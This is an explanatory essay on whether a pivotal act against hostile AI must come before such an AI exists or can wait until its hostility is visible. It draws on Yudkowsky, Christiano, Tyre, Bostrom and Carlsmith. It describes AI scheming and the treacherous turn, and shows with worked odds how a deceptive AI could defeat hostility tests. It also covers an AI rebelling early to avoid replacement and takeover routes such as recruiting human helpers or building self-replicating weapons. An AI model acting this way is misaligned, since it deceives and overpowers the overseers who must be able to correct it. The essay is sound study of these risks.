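# Must a Pivotal Act Come Before a Hostile AI Exists, or Can Intervention Wait Until Its Hostility Is Visible?

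## The question, its terms and where it came from

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-term prospects, typically by preventing anyone from building an AI that would kill or disempower people. Writers who think humanity needs such an act usually argue that it must come early, because nobody will be able to beat a hostile AI far cleverer than any human once it is running. Others suspect that people who still had more power than the AI could wait until its hostility became visible and then stop it, provided it had not yet gathered enough resources to win.

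Intervening early means acting against AI projects that have hurt nobody, including some that never would. Waiting spares those projects, but it depends on people noticing the danger in time and having an effective response ready.

### AGI, superintelligence and hostility

The discussion usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed a measurable standard, under which an AGI matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its abilities. They suggested adapting psychologists' tests of people to measure ten areas, such as reasoning,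 working memory and visual processing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both standards, partly on the ground that human cognition is not very general.

This disagreement matters less for questions of timing than one might expect. An AI that failed a memory test could still be dangerous if it were good enough at hacking or weapons design, while a single system with the abilities of one well-educated adult would not threaten civilisation. Many such systems could, and there might soon be many after the first, because even an AGI that was expensive to develop would be cheap to copy, as Yampolskiy (2015) notes.

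Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), writing about national security, define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Researchers disagree about whether it would last days or decades.

A "hostile" AI need not bear anyone ill will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped much of this field, once gave the economist Bryan Caplan the reasoning as a list of statements, which Caplan (2016) published with his replies. One statement is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can pursue practically any goal intelligently, so intelligence alone does not guarantee decency. Caplan agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice". Another is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. Yudkowsky's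 example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It does not hate people, but their bodies contain atoms it could use, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips.

The goal in this example hardly matters. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, make the same point about a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. More resources would help with that too, and the resources within reach are the ones people depend on. They add that humans might be in no better position to negotiate with such a machine than chimpanzees are with humans. Yampolskiy sets an even lower minimum condition, suggesting that mere indifference to human survival could be enough.

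A hostile AI is one whose goals would lead it to disempower or kill people if it could. Because this definition depends on what a system would do with power it may not have yet, a hostile AI can go a long time without doing anything hostile.

The opposite of a hostile AI is a friendly AI, which reliably acts for the people or values it is meant to serve. Yudkowsky coined this term as well. A friendly AI need not be personable, or even sentient, according to *Friendly artificial intelligence*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place. Since about 2015, researchers have mostly used "aligned" instead. "Friendly" is still used in discussions of conflict between AI systems, perhaps because it pairs naturally with "hostile".

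### What counts as a pivotal act

The standard account of the term is *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that explained the vocabulary of AI alignment. It defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It also labels this a guarded term, meaning one that people should keep narrow because they will have motives to stretch it. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety. A researcher might prefer to write a paper about robotic cars putting truckers out of work, because that topic is more manageable. The researcher could argue that the paper is relevant because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Even if every step were true, the paper would be only one small influence among thousands, and the guarded definition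 is meant to exclude it.

Researchers at first applied "pivotal" to disasters as well as successes, so an AI converting everything within reach into paperclips would have been a "pivotal catastrophe". This left them without a precise term for the successes alone. By late 2021 they had narrowed "pivotal act" to good events that secure a win or make one drastically more likely, and they now call the disasters existential catastrophes.

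An act can be pivotal without guaranteeing success. In one of Arbital's examples, a limited AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the resulting emulations at ten thousand times normal speed, so that a century of thought takes less than four days. The researchers might still fail to work out how to make advanced AI safe. But they would have practically unlimited time to check their work instead of racing the rest of the world, and that improves the odds enough for the act to count as pivotal.

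A second illustration is a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for bad, and someone deals until an ace turns up. A joker that permanently kept all aces from appearing would transform the game, though not necessarily for the better. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that improved even odds of a red ace by one percentage point would be well worth playing but too weak to count as pivotal, and one that slowed the dealing by 1% would not matter on this scale. The entry's list of real candidates includes a large enhancement of human intelligence, and a limited AGI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a while and with acceptable collateral damage. The list does not include curing cancer, and a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies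 is a borderline case.

This definition doesn't specify when the act must happen. Enhancing human intelligence could come decades before any dangerous AI exists. Destroying a hostile AI a week after its launch might also qualify, if that ended the danger from hostile AI. The card game, however, includes an assumption about timing. Dealing stops at the first black ace, so nobody can catch a hostile superintelligence and shut it down before it wins. The dispute is over whether somebody could do so in reality.

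The card game also shows that a plan to wait must do more than shut down one hostile AI, because the rest of the deck remains. The response must also prevent the next one or leave defenders able to stop each one as it appears. Otherwise it only delays the threat, which is not a pivotal act by Arbital's standard.

### The timing question

In October 2023 Eli Tyre posted an essay on LessWrong, *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, which set out the conditions under which a pivotal act would have to be pre-emptive, coming before a hostile superintelligence is switched on. In one of the two comments it drew, a reader asked instead when a dominant friendly AGI would need to intervene to stop a hostile AGI from killing everyone. The reader wrote that on the pivotal-act view it must do so before the hostile AGI emerges, but that it might be possible to intervene "slightly later", once the system's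 hostility had become apparent and while it still lacked the resources to do much harm.

The reader hoped only to catch a hostile AI while it was still much weaker than its opponents, rather than let it grow and then fight it on equal terms. The same comment calls it almost impossible to trust that defence will have the advantage over attack, because defenders would need that advantage against every method of attack, including methods nobody has thought of. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, another LessWrong post, presents a similar pair of options. It holds that aligned AI could remove the threat from misaligned AI either by ensuring that nobody creates it or by keeping it from ever accumulating the resources to be dangerous.

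Four terms make the question precise. Emergence is the moment when a hostile AI capable of becoming a mortal threat first runs. Recognition is the moment when those able to act can tell that the system is hostile, with enough confidence to act on it. The response delay is the time between recognition and an intervention taking effect. The point of no return is the moment after which no available intervention would stop the hostile AI. Writing R for the time of recognition, D for the response delay and N for the point of no return, waiting can work only if

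R + D < N.

The intervention window is the time between R and N, if there is any, and the response has to fit inside it. Suppose a hostile AI emerges on day 0 and passes the point of no return on day 100. If its overseers recognise its hostility on day 60 and need 20 days to respond, they finish on day 80, in time to stop it. If they don't recognise it until day 85, they finish on day 105, which is too late even though they recognised the hostility 15 days before the point of no return.

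The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since an intervention can arrive in time and still fail. People could also pass the point of no return without knowing it. Recognition counts only if it reaches someone with the authority to shut the system down, so an engineer who is sure the system is hostile but cannot persuade any such person has not started the response. The hostile AI also has an incentive to shorten the window, by hiding its aims to delay recognition and by acquiring resources quickly to reach the point of no return sooner.

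In these terms, the pivotal-act view is that the window is empty or too short to use. This could be because a hostile AI becomes unstoppable almost as soon as it runs, or because it stays convincingly well behaved until it is unstoppable. The two possibilities require different evidence, and someone could accept one while doubting the other.

### Four moments for acting

An intervention could come before emergence, between emergence and recognition, after recognition, or after the AI has begun its attack.

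Before a hostile AI exists, an intervention can only target what might produce one, such as other developers' projects, chips or research. It will also hit projects that would have turned out harmless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a version of this between states, in which any country's aggressive bid for dominance through AI prompts rivals to sabotage it, whatever goals the resulting AI might have.

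Between emergence and recognition, the hostile AI exists but nobody able to act knows it. An intervention can still stop it, for instance if a ban or a safety rule covers every system above a certain size and the hostile AI is one of them. This period is easy to overlook because, to those who could act, it looks the same as the period before emergence. An actor who intends to strike before any hostile AI exists cannot confirm that none does, and may strike after one has emerged.

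The reader's comment referred to acting after recognition. This response can be limited to one system and its copies, and it is far easier to justify to everyone else. But it is the only one of the four that depends on telling hostile systems from friendly ones while the hostile ones still look harmless.

Once an attack has begun, recognising the AI's hostility is no longer a problem, and the only task left is defence. Whether defence could succeed depends on how the attack unfolds. A campaign that took months might leave openings, but in Yudkowsky's well-known scenario everyone on Earth dies within the same second, leaving nobody to respond.

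### Who would act

All of this assumes that somebody is strong enough to act. In the comment, the reader assumes it too by calling the friendly AGI "dominant". If nobody is that strong, the choice between acting early and acting late hardly arises.

The usual candidate is an AI company. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch, a critic of the idea, describes the common picture, in which a development team uses an aligned AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, though not necessarily by violence. Companies have also begun to describe a more defensive role, which is closer to a late response than to a pivotal act. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that powerful, aligned AI will be needed "to protect against rogue agents in real time", but warned that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

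Tyre also allows for a nation-state or a coalition of states. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch favours many institutions and states working piecemeal towards the same result, which he considers safer and more practical than a single act by a single institution. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), hopes that whoever first controls an AGI will declare a global moratorium on building more, win other governments' support by sharing the benefits, and use the AGI to enforce the ban. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes an older proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would hold back unfriendly AIs until people had solved the safety problems.

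These actors would not all need the same kind of power. Preventing a hostile AI from existing mainly requires power over people and equipment, which a government could have without owning any advanced AI. Stopping a hostile AI that is already running requires power over the AI itself, which may take another AI of comparable ability. Anyone who relies on a friendly AGI for this has to be right that it is friendly, because a hostile system mistaken for a friendly one could be given the job and would start with the advantage the plan assumes.

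## Why the pivotal-act view puts action before emergence

The case for acting before a hostile AI exists comes mainly from Yudkowsky. Its best-known version is *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of more than forty reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, which MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, hosts on its website. The first seven points form an argument for a pivotal act, in five steps:

1. An AI far cleverer than people could overpower humanity from a small start.
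2. If the first such AI to run is hostile, nobody gets a second try.
3. Other developers will be able to build such an AI within about two years of the first.
4. A weak, safe AI in the first developer's hands would not stop the others.
5. So the first developer must use a powerful AGI to stop them, while few or no others have one.

### A small start and a single try

Yudkowsky expects AI to pass the human level quickly, and his evidence is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go is an unusually easy case because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and easily play millions of games, while nobody can rehearse conquering the world that way. But an AI might not need to rehearse. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, argued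 that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could develop abilities that people would have very little chance of matching or controlling.

The attack that Yudkowsky usually describes begins with an AI that has little more than an internet connection. It gets help from people who don't know they are working for an AI, develops a self-replicating weapon, spreads it around the world unnoticed and kills everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would find a method at least as effective. Showing that this weapon could not work would therefore not refute the first step of the argument, which rests on a general expectation about what great intelligence can achieve. That expectation is hard to test in advance.

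Even critics tend to grant this step. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the list, Christiano (2022) agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control of their future if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere. He also thinks an AI catastrophe could well be an abrupt coup that leaves little opportunity for resistance.

The second step concerns what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI at a level of intelligence where a hostile one would kill everybody. Whether a try is critical depends on the AI's access as well as its ability. An AI that could design the weapon makes the try critical if its operators have authorised it to build such things, or if it can get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to help. An AI that could break into enough computers to build something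 cleverer than itself also makes the try critical. Developers can survive failures below this level and learn from them.

Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he complains that Yudkowsky often slides from this to the different claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky grants that people can learn many things from weaker systems, but he worries that many problems will not show up in them. For example, if AIs deliberately deceiving their programmers is about average in how early it appears, then around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after the deception does. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception early, and that once they have solved it they can study the rest.

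### Why one careful developer is not enough

A developer who got through the first critical try would still have competitors. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He thinks that if all the large developers agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the problem, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

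The two years are a guess, and theft could make the gap much shorter. Christiano told Patel that China could steal a superintelligence from an American company during a burst of rapid progress. Slowing down would then be too risky for the company, even if it saw its own models going wrong. But governments may restrict AI better than Yudkowsky expects. Christiano calls this a difficult policy problem of a kind countries have often failed to solve, but he gives success much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

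Competition also makes recognising a hostile AI less useful. *AGI Ruin* describes a case where researchers can see that a medium-strength AI is planning to kill people. If their company refuses to run it, a less careful company destroys the world two years later, because people can know that one system is hostile without knowing how to build a stronger one that isn't.

Solving alignment would not remove the problem either. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd imagines a world with many AGIs that obey their owners and can improve themselves. Sooner or later, an owner orders one of them to hide, improve itself and take over. That AGI could build self-replicating factories, underground if necessary, and keep developing weapons until it had one that worked well enough.

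This is why Yudkowsky objects to plans to build only weak and safe AI. He remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later. He argues that the first developer has to do something large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that could do so.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which an AGI would use tiny machines to find and destroy every graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which developers train and run most AI. He does not recommend this, because the machines would have to work in a very complicated environment, which would make the AGI needlessly hard to align. He thinks people cannot respectably discuss any of the known pivotal acts, so he chose an example he could honestly say he doesn't support. He means it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He admits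 that if it were not an overestimate, burning all GPUs would be the least powerful act that worked, and he would have to endorse it.

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test clever proposals for aligning AI. He asks how one would use each one to align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He reports that many proposals fail because they apply only to systems too weak to do this.

### An AGI strong enough to help is strong enough to kill

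Yudkowsky argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning that no AGI too weak to be dangerous could enable a developer to stop all other AGI projects. People can't stop those projects with their present abilities, because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as they are. They therefore need a system that comes up with plans they could not have made themselves. But then they can't work out all the consequences of those plans before carrying them out, and the system is clever enough to kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* he compares such an AGI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively prevent it.

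Training is another obstacle. Today's AI learns tasks through enormous amounts of practice, but an AGI couldn't practice burning all GPUs by failing a thousand times, because people would notice the attempts.

Christiano disputes both parts of this reasoning. He points out that in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than having it. He also expects AIs to carry out big technological projects by practising small tasks with quick feedback, then combining the resulting skills in large collaborations that at first include many people.

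Yudkowsky's argument also overlooks the quantity of work AIs could do. A million AIs with the abilities of good engineers could do things that people cannot do now, using only ideas that a good engineer could follow. This may not be enough to stop rival developers, who would soon have a million AI engineers of their own. But this kind of power does not obviously involve plans that nobody can check.

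The dispute is about which of two thresholds comes first. A reader described them in a comment on *Continuity Assumptions*, a LessWrong post about whether AI will progress smoothly or in jumps. At threshold X, an AI could kill everyone if people had not worked out how to control it. At threshold Y, a developer and its AI could carry out a pivotal act. The reader interprets Yudkowsky as claiming that X comes before Y. This could be true even if progress were perfectly smooth, so showing that progress is smooth would not be enough to refute him. A critic would need to name a pivotal act that becomes possible before X.

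If Yudkowsky has the order right, a developer who wants to save the world from a dangerous AGI must first run one. He accepts this, and would even settle for an AGI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, which suggests how bad he thinks the alternatives are. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees that a pivotal act cannot be safe, and concludes that nobody should encourage a single actor to attempt one. Christiano adds that existing states would rightly see the power needed for such an act as a threat to their existence.

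### When conflict favours striking first

Yudkowsky's scenario has particular features that make it impossible to wait, and a different kind of conflict might lack them. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Tyre works out which features matter. A pre-emptive act is necessary, he concludes, if powerful AIs can find a weapon that meets two conditions. It must either be offence-dominant, meaning that attacking with it is easier than defending against it, or favour the more intelligent side over the better-equipped one. And attackers must be able to develop and use it cheaply or quietly. In symbols, with w standing for any weapon or method of attack, the condition is

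∃w [(O(w) ∨ I(w)) ∧ (C(w) ∨ Q(w))],

where O means offence-dominant, I means favouring intelligence, C means cheap and Q means quiet.

Offence-dominance matters because it determines whether defence is an alternative to striking first. Yudkowsky's scenario assumes that no defence against the self-replicating weapon exists. If the same technology could just as easily be used to build something that reliably destroyed the weapon, building that defence would make at least as much sense as attacking every potential attacker.

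Tyre illustrates the contest between intelligence and resources with two AIs that fight each other with fleets of drones. One has a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, so the second uses better tactics and the first needs more drones to make up for it. If the first AI's side are defenders who start with most of the world's factories, they can build 20% more drones, but not a thousand times as many. The same tradeoff arises in chess, where a large enough handicap makes up for a given difference in skill, and between companies, where one may have a cleverer AI and the other ten times the computing power. Tyre does not estimate how many more resources it takes to offset a given advantage in intelligence, and he notes that the amount probably changes with the level of intelligence.

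Cost determines whether a ban could work instead. Nuclear weapons are strongly offence-dominant, since a country can do little about a launch except threaten to retaliate. But they require scarce uranium and a complicated development process, which has let other countries limit the number of nuclear powers to about nine. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with common household materials, the world would have very little hope of preventing it. It might therefore be possible to ban a dangerous weapon that is expensive and conspicuous. But governments would have to predict each such weapon before an AI invented it, and hope that all of them turned out to be expensive. Tyre adds that a world capable of this would do better to ban AGI itself, since the other weapons would come from it.

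### An attacker chooses where to fight

The symbol ∃ in the condition means "there is at least one", so Tyre needs to show only that some weapon favours attackers, not that most do. Since defenders need the advantage everywhere, an attacker can search all the possible methods for one that they cannot stop. The same reasoning applies to intelligence. Even if material resources decided the outcome in every domain but one, an intelligent AI would choose that one and perhaps use what it won there to gain resources for the others.

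This is demanding for defenders even if they would probably stop any single attack. Suppose there are twenty methods of attack, each sufficient for a takeover, and the defence has an independent 95% chance of holding against each one. The probability that it holds against all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chances would not really be independent, since good computer security protects power grids, laboratories and weapons at once, so the true figure could be considerably higher. It would still fall with every method of attack the defenders overlooked.

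The "single domain theorem" in the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. This is true more or less by definition, and the hard part is deciding which domains are sufficient. The reader who described the two thresholds also listed what people would need in place before an out-of-control AI could strike, including defences against engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid and attempts to trick or hack countries into nuclear war. That reader thought humanity would probably survive a failure in any one area on the list except self-replicating nanotechnology, but not a failure in two or three.

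One of Tyre's readers objected that, by his reasoning, Russia should obviously have been able to demolish Ukraine because it could choose any method of attack, yet it could not. An advantage in one area can also fail to decide a war, as when German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the First World War but Germany still lost.

Tyre was unsure how to answer but suggested two explanations. The first is that aggressors usually want to take something from their victims, so they rarely fight to annihilate them. Russia, for example, could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons if that had been its aim. He guessed that AIs would fight to the death more often if their motive was to remove a future competitor. The second explanation is that very one-sided conflicts don't last, so the conflicts in the historical record are mostly balanced ones.

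The first explanation is better, but it applies only to an attacker that doesn't need what it destroys. A hostile AI that still depended on human power stations and chip factories would have a reason to delay its attack until it could replace them.

*The offense defense balance rarely changes* argues more generally from history, citing the fact that computer viruses have never grown to endanger much of the internet. A commenter replied that the balance had shifted enormously, towards defence. Before the 1970s, people commonly assumed that public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets safely, was impossible. Without it, people would have put far less of the economy online, and they could still have observed that viruses endangered little of the internet. A record of little damage may therefore mean only that people keep valuable things away from places they cannot defend. The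 example also shows that a new invention can help the defence as much as the attack.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects AI to provide many such inventions. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) discusses a scenario in which the leading AI covers the world's fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030. He argues that the second-strongest AI could then surely equip buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters against engineered diseases by the same date. His point about ability is fair, but defenders also need permission. The Existential Risk Observatory notes that an AI working for people has to obey the law, while a hostile one can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire helpers. Defenders would have legal money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities, and the Observatory does not say which side would have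 the overall advantage. Defenders are also limited by how far people trust their AI. An army is unlikely to give even a friendly AI full access to the computers that control its nuclear weapons, although the AI might need that access to protect them.

Finally, Tyre argues that a balance favouring defenders would not last. The phalanx dominated the battlefield until stirrups let mounted knights brace themselves as they charged, and the knights dominated it until longbows and firearms. With AI doing the science, he expects the next generation of weapons within months, and each generation could give attackers a decisive advantage. If the chance of that were 10% each time, the chance that defenders would still be safe after seven generations would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

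Tyre concludes that it is only a matter of time. This follows if the risk per generation stays constant, but not if defences accumulate and the risk shrinks fast enough. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each generation, defenders would have about an 81% chance of staying safe forever. Tyre himself notes that very intelligent opponents might foresee the whole series of weapons and countermeasures. They might then build only the last ones, and it is hard to say whom that would favour.

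### A world that could do without a pivotal act

Tyre also describes what would have to be true for humanity to manage without a pre-emptive act. Conflict would have to lack the features that make waiting impossible. Takeoff would have to be decentralised, so that the strongest AI was never much stronger than the second strongest. There would also have to be many AIs that were at least relatively well aligned and did not collude against people. These AIs could then form what Tyre calls a lattice, in which they all punish any AI that breaks certain rules against destruction. An AI that expected to lose a rebellion would do better to help enforce the rules, even if it did not value them.

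The lattice restrains hostile AIs only while each expects the others to resist it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and not with humanity, because they could inspect each other's code and make binding agreements that humans could not join. Christiano doubts that this will matter early on, because he expects the first powerful AIs to be too messy for anyone, including other AIs, to predict from their code. He also thinks developers can train AIs to compete, for instance by selecting for those that raise good objections to other AIs' proposals. If he is right, the lattice could work for a time, but it would be least reliable once the AIs were much smarter than the people training them.

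### Weaker AIs come first

Yudkowsky's stories usually feature an extraordinarily powerful AI in a society much like today's. Christiano agrees that this would end in disaster, but he considers it very unlikely. He argues that before any AI can win in a single move with a technology nobody else has mastered, slightly weaker AIs will either have killed people by more boring methods or have radically advanced human technology, presumably including its defences.

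For this reason Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. Aligned AIs could greatly reduce the danger without any single decisive step, by speeding up alignment research and by showing convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. They could also use up the "free energy", such as easy profits and insecure computers, that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Yudkowsky often imagines AIs that conceal their abilities while they wait. Christiano answers that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against AIs that hold back.

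*Continuity Assumptions* extends the objection by tracing many of Yudkowsky's points, including the single critical try and the lack of weak pivotal acts, to an assumption that AI changes in jumps. If generality, power and skill at deception all grow gradually, there will be intermediate AIs, such as ones that try to deceive people but are bad at it. Developers would then probably get more than one try, and could slow down when they saw a worrying trend steepen.

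A reader countered with a hypothetical AI that goes from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. Its progress is mathematically continuous, but the stages in between are of little use to anyone. The post's author replied that sensible developers would be watching and would stop the training in time. Another reader suggested a more practical criterion, which treats a continuous change as a jump if it happens faster than people can react. Gradual progress therefore helps only if the AI stays dangerous but beatable long enough for people to recognize the danger and respond.

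Christiano thought this stage could be short. In 2022 he expected AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, with a real chance of months. In November 2026 he told Patel there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down, and he put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In a lecture reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development went ahead as fast as possible. These are one expert's judgements, but they show that a person can reject sudden jumps and still expect very little time.

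### The need for prevention and its deadline

If the five steps are sound, they establish that somebody must prevent the construction of hostile AI, and that preventing it once is not enough. They establish less about when somebody must act. The deadline in Yudkowsky's argument is the day the next developer catches up, which comes after the first AGI has emerged, because the first AGI is used to carry out the pivotal act. The plan contains no pivotal act against a first AGI that is itself hostile, and instead requires the developer to have aligned it.

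The act must come before any hostile AI emerges only if the time between emergence and the point of no return is too short to use. The first step does not establish this, since an AI that could overpower humanity from a small start might still need a year to do it. A cheap weapon can also take a long time to develop. Even in the scenario where everyone dies at once, the AI must first find helpers, build the weapon and spread it around the world. People fail to stop it because they don't notice, so the scenario depends on concealment as well as speed.

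Tyre himself describes a slower route. If hacking, persuasion and nanotechnology all turned out to favour defenders, a hostile AI could still beat the stock market, develop better products and make faster progress in AI research. Over months or years it might become richer as well as cleverer than its opponents, and then use an overwhelming number of drones to win something like an ordinary war.

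The takeover that Christiano described in November 2026 would also be a campaign rather than a single strike. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI could recruit human allies and play groups of people off against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI had gone rogue or the government was abusing its power. Such a campaign would give defenders more time than a simultaneous strike, but the confusion would slow them down.

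Game theory also leaves the date open. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AGI that people might shut down. If the AGI has a discount factor of 0.99, so that it values each time step 1% less than the one before, even a 1% chance of shutdown per step gives it a strong incentive to remove the threat. For an AGI that gains one unit per step, that risk roughly halves the value of its future, from 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 units to 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. The paper proves that if such an AGI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, no stable cooperation is possible, and a rational policymaker who foresees this will shut it down or pre-empt it. The policymaker could do so either by shutting down an existing AGI or by preventing its construction.

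One can also agree that action must come before emergence but reject the pivotal act. Christiano now wants AI companies to pause their work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." Such a pause would come before emergence and would not require anyone to run a dangerous AGI, but on its own it would only postpone the danger.

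## When a hostile AI can be told from a friendly one

Waiting can work only if somebody recognises a hostile AI before the point of no return. Watching how an AI behaves may not be enough, because a hostile AI that is still too weak to win may behave just as well as a friendly one. Misbehaving would only lead people to shut it down or retrain it.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, a hostile AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so more convincingly as it becomes cleverer. Once it is strong enough to win, it attacks without warning. Bostrom was criticising a plan in which developers study an AI in a closed environment and release it only after it has behaved well for a long time. A hostile AI would also behave well in order to be released, and a clever one can work out what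 its developers hope to see.

Bostrom also describes how experience could mislead a whole society. In his scenario, driverless vehicles occasionally crash and a military drone kills civilians. Each accident turns out to have happened because the system was not smart enough, and accidents become rarer as the systems improve. People conclude from years of good data that smarter AI is safer, but the pattern holds only until an AI is smart enough to hide its aims.

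*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether ordinary training would produce a schemer, meaning an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. If performing well is a good way to gain power, a very wide range of goals would give an AI a reason to do it. Far fewer goals would lead an AI to perform well without an ulterior motive, so training could easily settle on a goal that leads to scheming. Carlsmith's rough guess was a 25% chance of scheming for an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues its goals coherently, understands its own situation and was trained with methods standard at the time. He thought fairly simple changes to training might lower that chance.

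Schemers might fake good behaviour. An AI that cares only about the reward for its current task will also fake it when that earns it more reward. Testers can expose this second kind of AI by openly offering it a reward for misbehaving, but a schemer would have reason to refuse.

### What a test can show

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change somebody's mind. Let H mean that an AI is hostile, F that it is friendly, and E the evidence. Then

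P(H | E) / P(F | E) = [P(H) / P(F)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | F)].

The left side is the odds that the AI is hostile given the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the evidence. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that a hostile AI would produce that evidence divided by the probability that a friendly one would. If both would answer a customer politely 99% of the time, a polite answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.99 = 1, so it doesn't change the odds. A million polite answers don't change them either, because each multiplies the odds by 1.

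A test for hostility is useful if hostile systems fail it more often than friendly ones do. For example, a test that flags 80% of hostile systems and wrongly flags 5% of friendly ones gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 16. If 1% of 10,000 systems are hostile, this test flags 80 of the 100 hostile systems and 495 of the 9,900 friendly ones, so only about 14% of the flagged systems are hostile.

| Share of all systems that are hostile | Chance that a flagged system is hostile | Chance that a system that passes is hostile |
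|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 84% | 6.6% |

A company that starts from a 1% chance that a system is hostile, and shuts down every system the test flags, should expect to be wrong in about six cases out of seven. Someone who starts from Carlsmith's 25% will be 84% sure that a flagged system is hostile. They can agree about how good the test is and still disagree about whether to act on it.

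A hostile AI planning a treacherous turn will try to pass the test if it recognises it, so the share of hostile systems flagged could fall from 80% to 5%, the rate at which friendly ones fail by accident. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, which gives no evidence either way. If a hostile AI avoided innocent mistakes so carefully that it failed only 1% of the time, passing would be very slight evidence of hostility, with a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

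Interpretability methods, which look inside an AI, may avoid some of this problem because they don't depend on what the AI chooses to do. But a positive result from them is more informative than a negative one. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, as hopeful that it can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Suppose a tool finds a hostile goal in 20% of hostile systems and mistakenly reports one in 0.1% of friendly systems. If the chance of hostility was 1% before the test, a positive result raises it to about 67%, while a negative result lowers it only to 0.8%.

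### Why a hostile AI might show itself early

The treacherous turn requires patience, which a hostile AI may be unable to afford. Let s be its chance of winning if it attacks now, L its chance if it attacks later, and k the chance that it will still exist then with the same goals. If it cares only about winning, it should wait when

s < k × L.

Suppose a hostile AI would have a 90% chance of winning if it attacked next year. If it is 90% likely to last until then, waiting gives it an 81% chance, so it does better by attacking now only if its current chance is higher than 81%. But developers replace their models often. If the AI is only 5% likely to last the year, waiting gives it a 4.5% chance, so it does better by attacking now even if its chance of winning is only 10%. The philosopher Toby Ord has made this point about a model that expects its developer to replace it within months. Such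 a model might rebel at the first opportunity with some prospect of success, because it would not last long enough to be sure of winning.

An AI could also misjudge its chances, since it may know little about the defences it would face. Or it might want something much smaller than control of the world, such as money or access to a particular computer, and go after it without thinking about how people would react.

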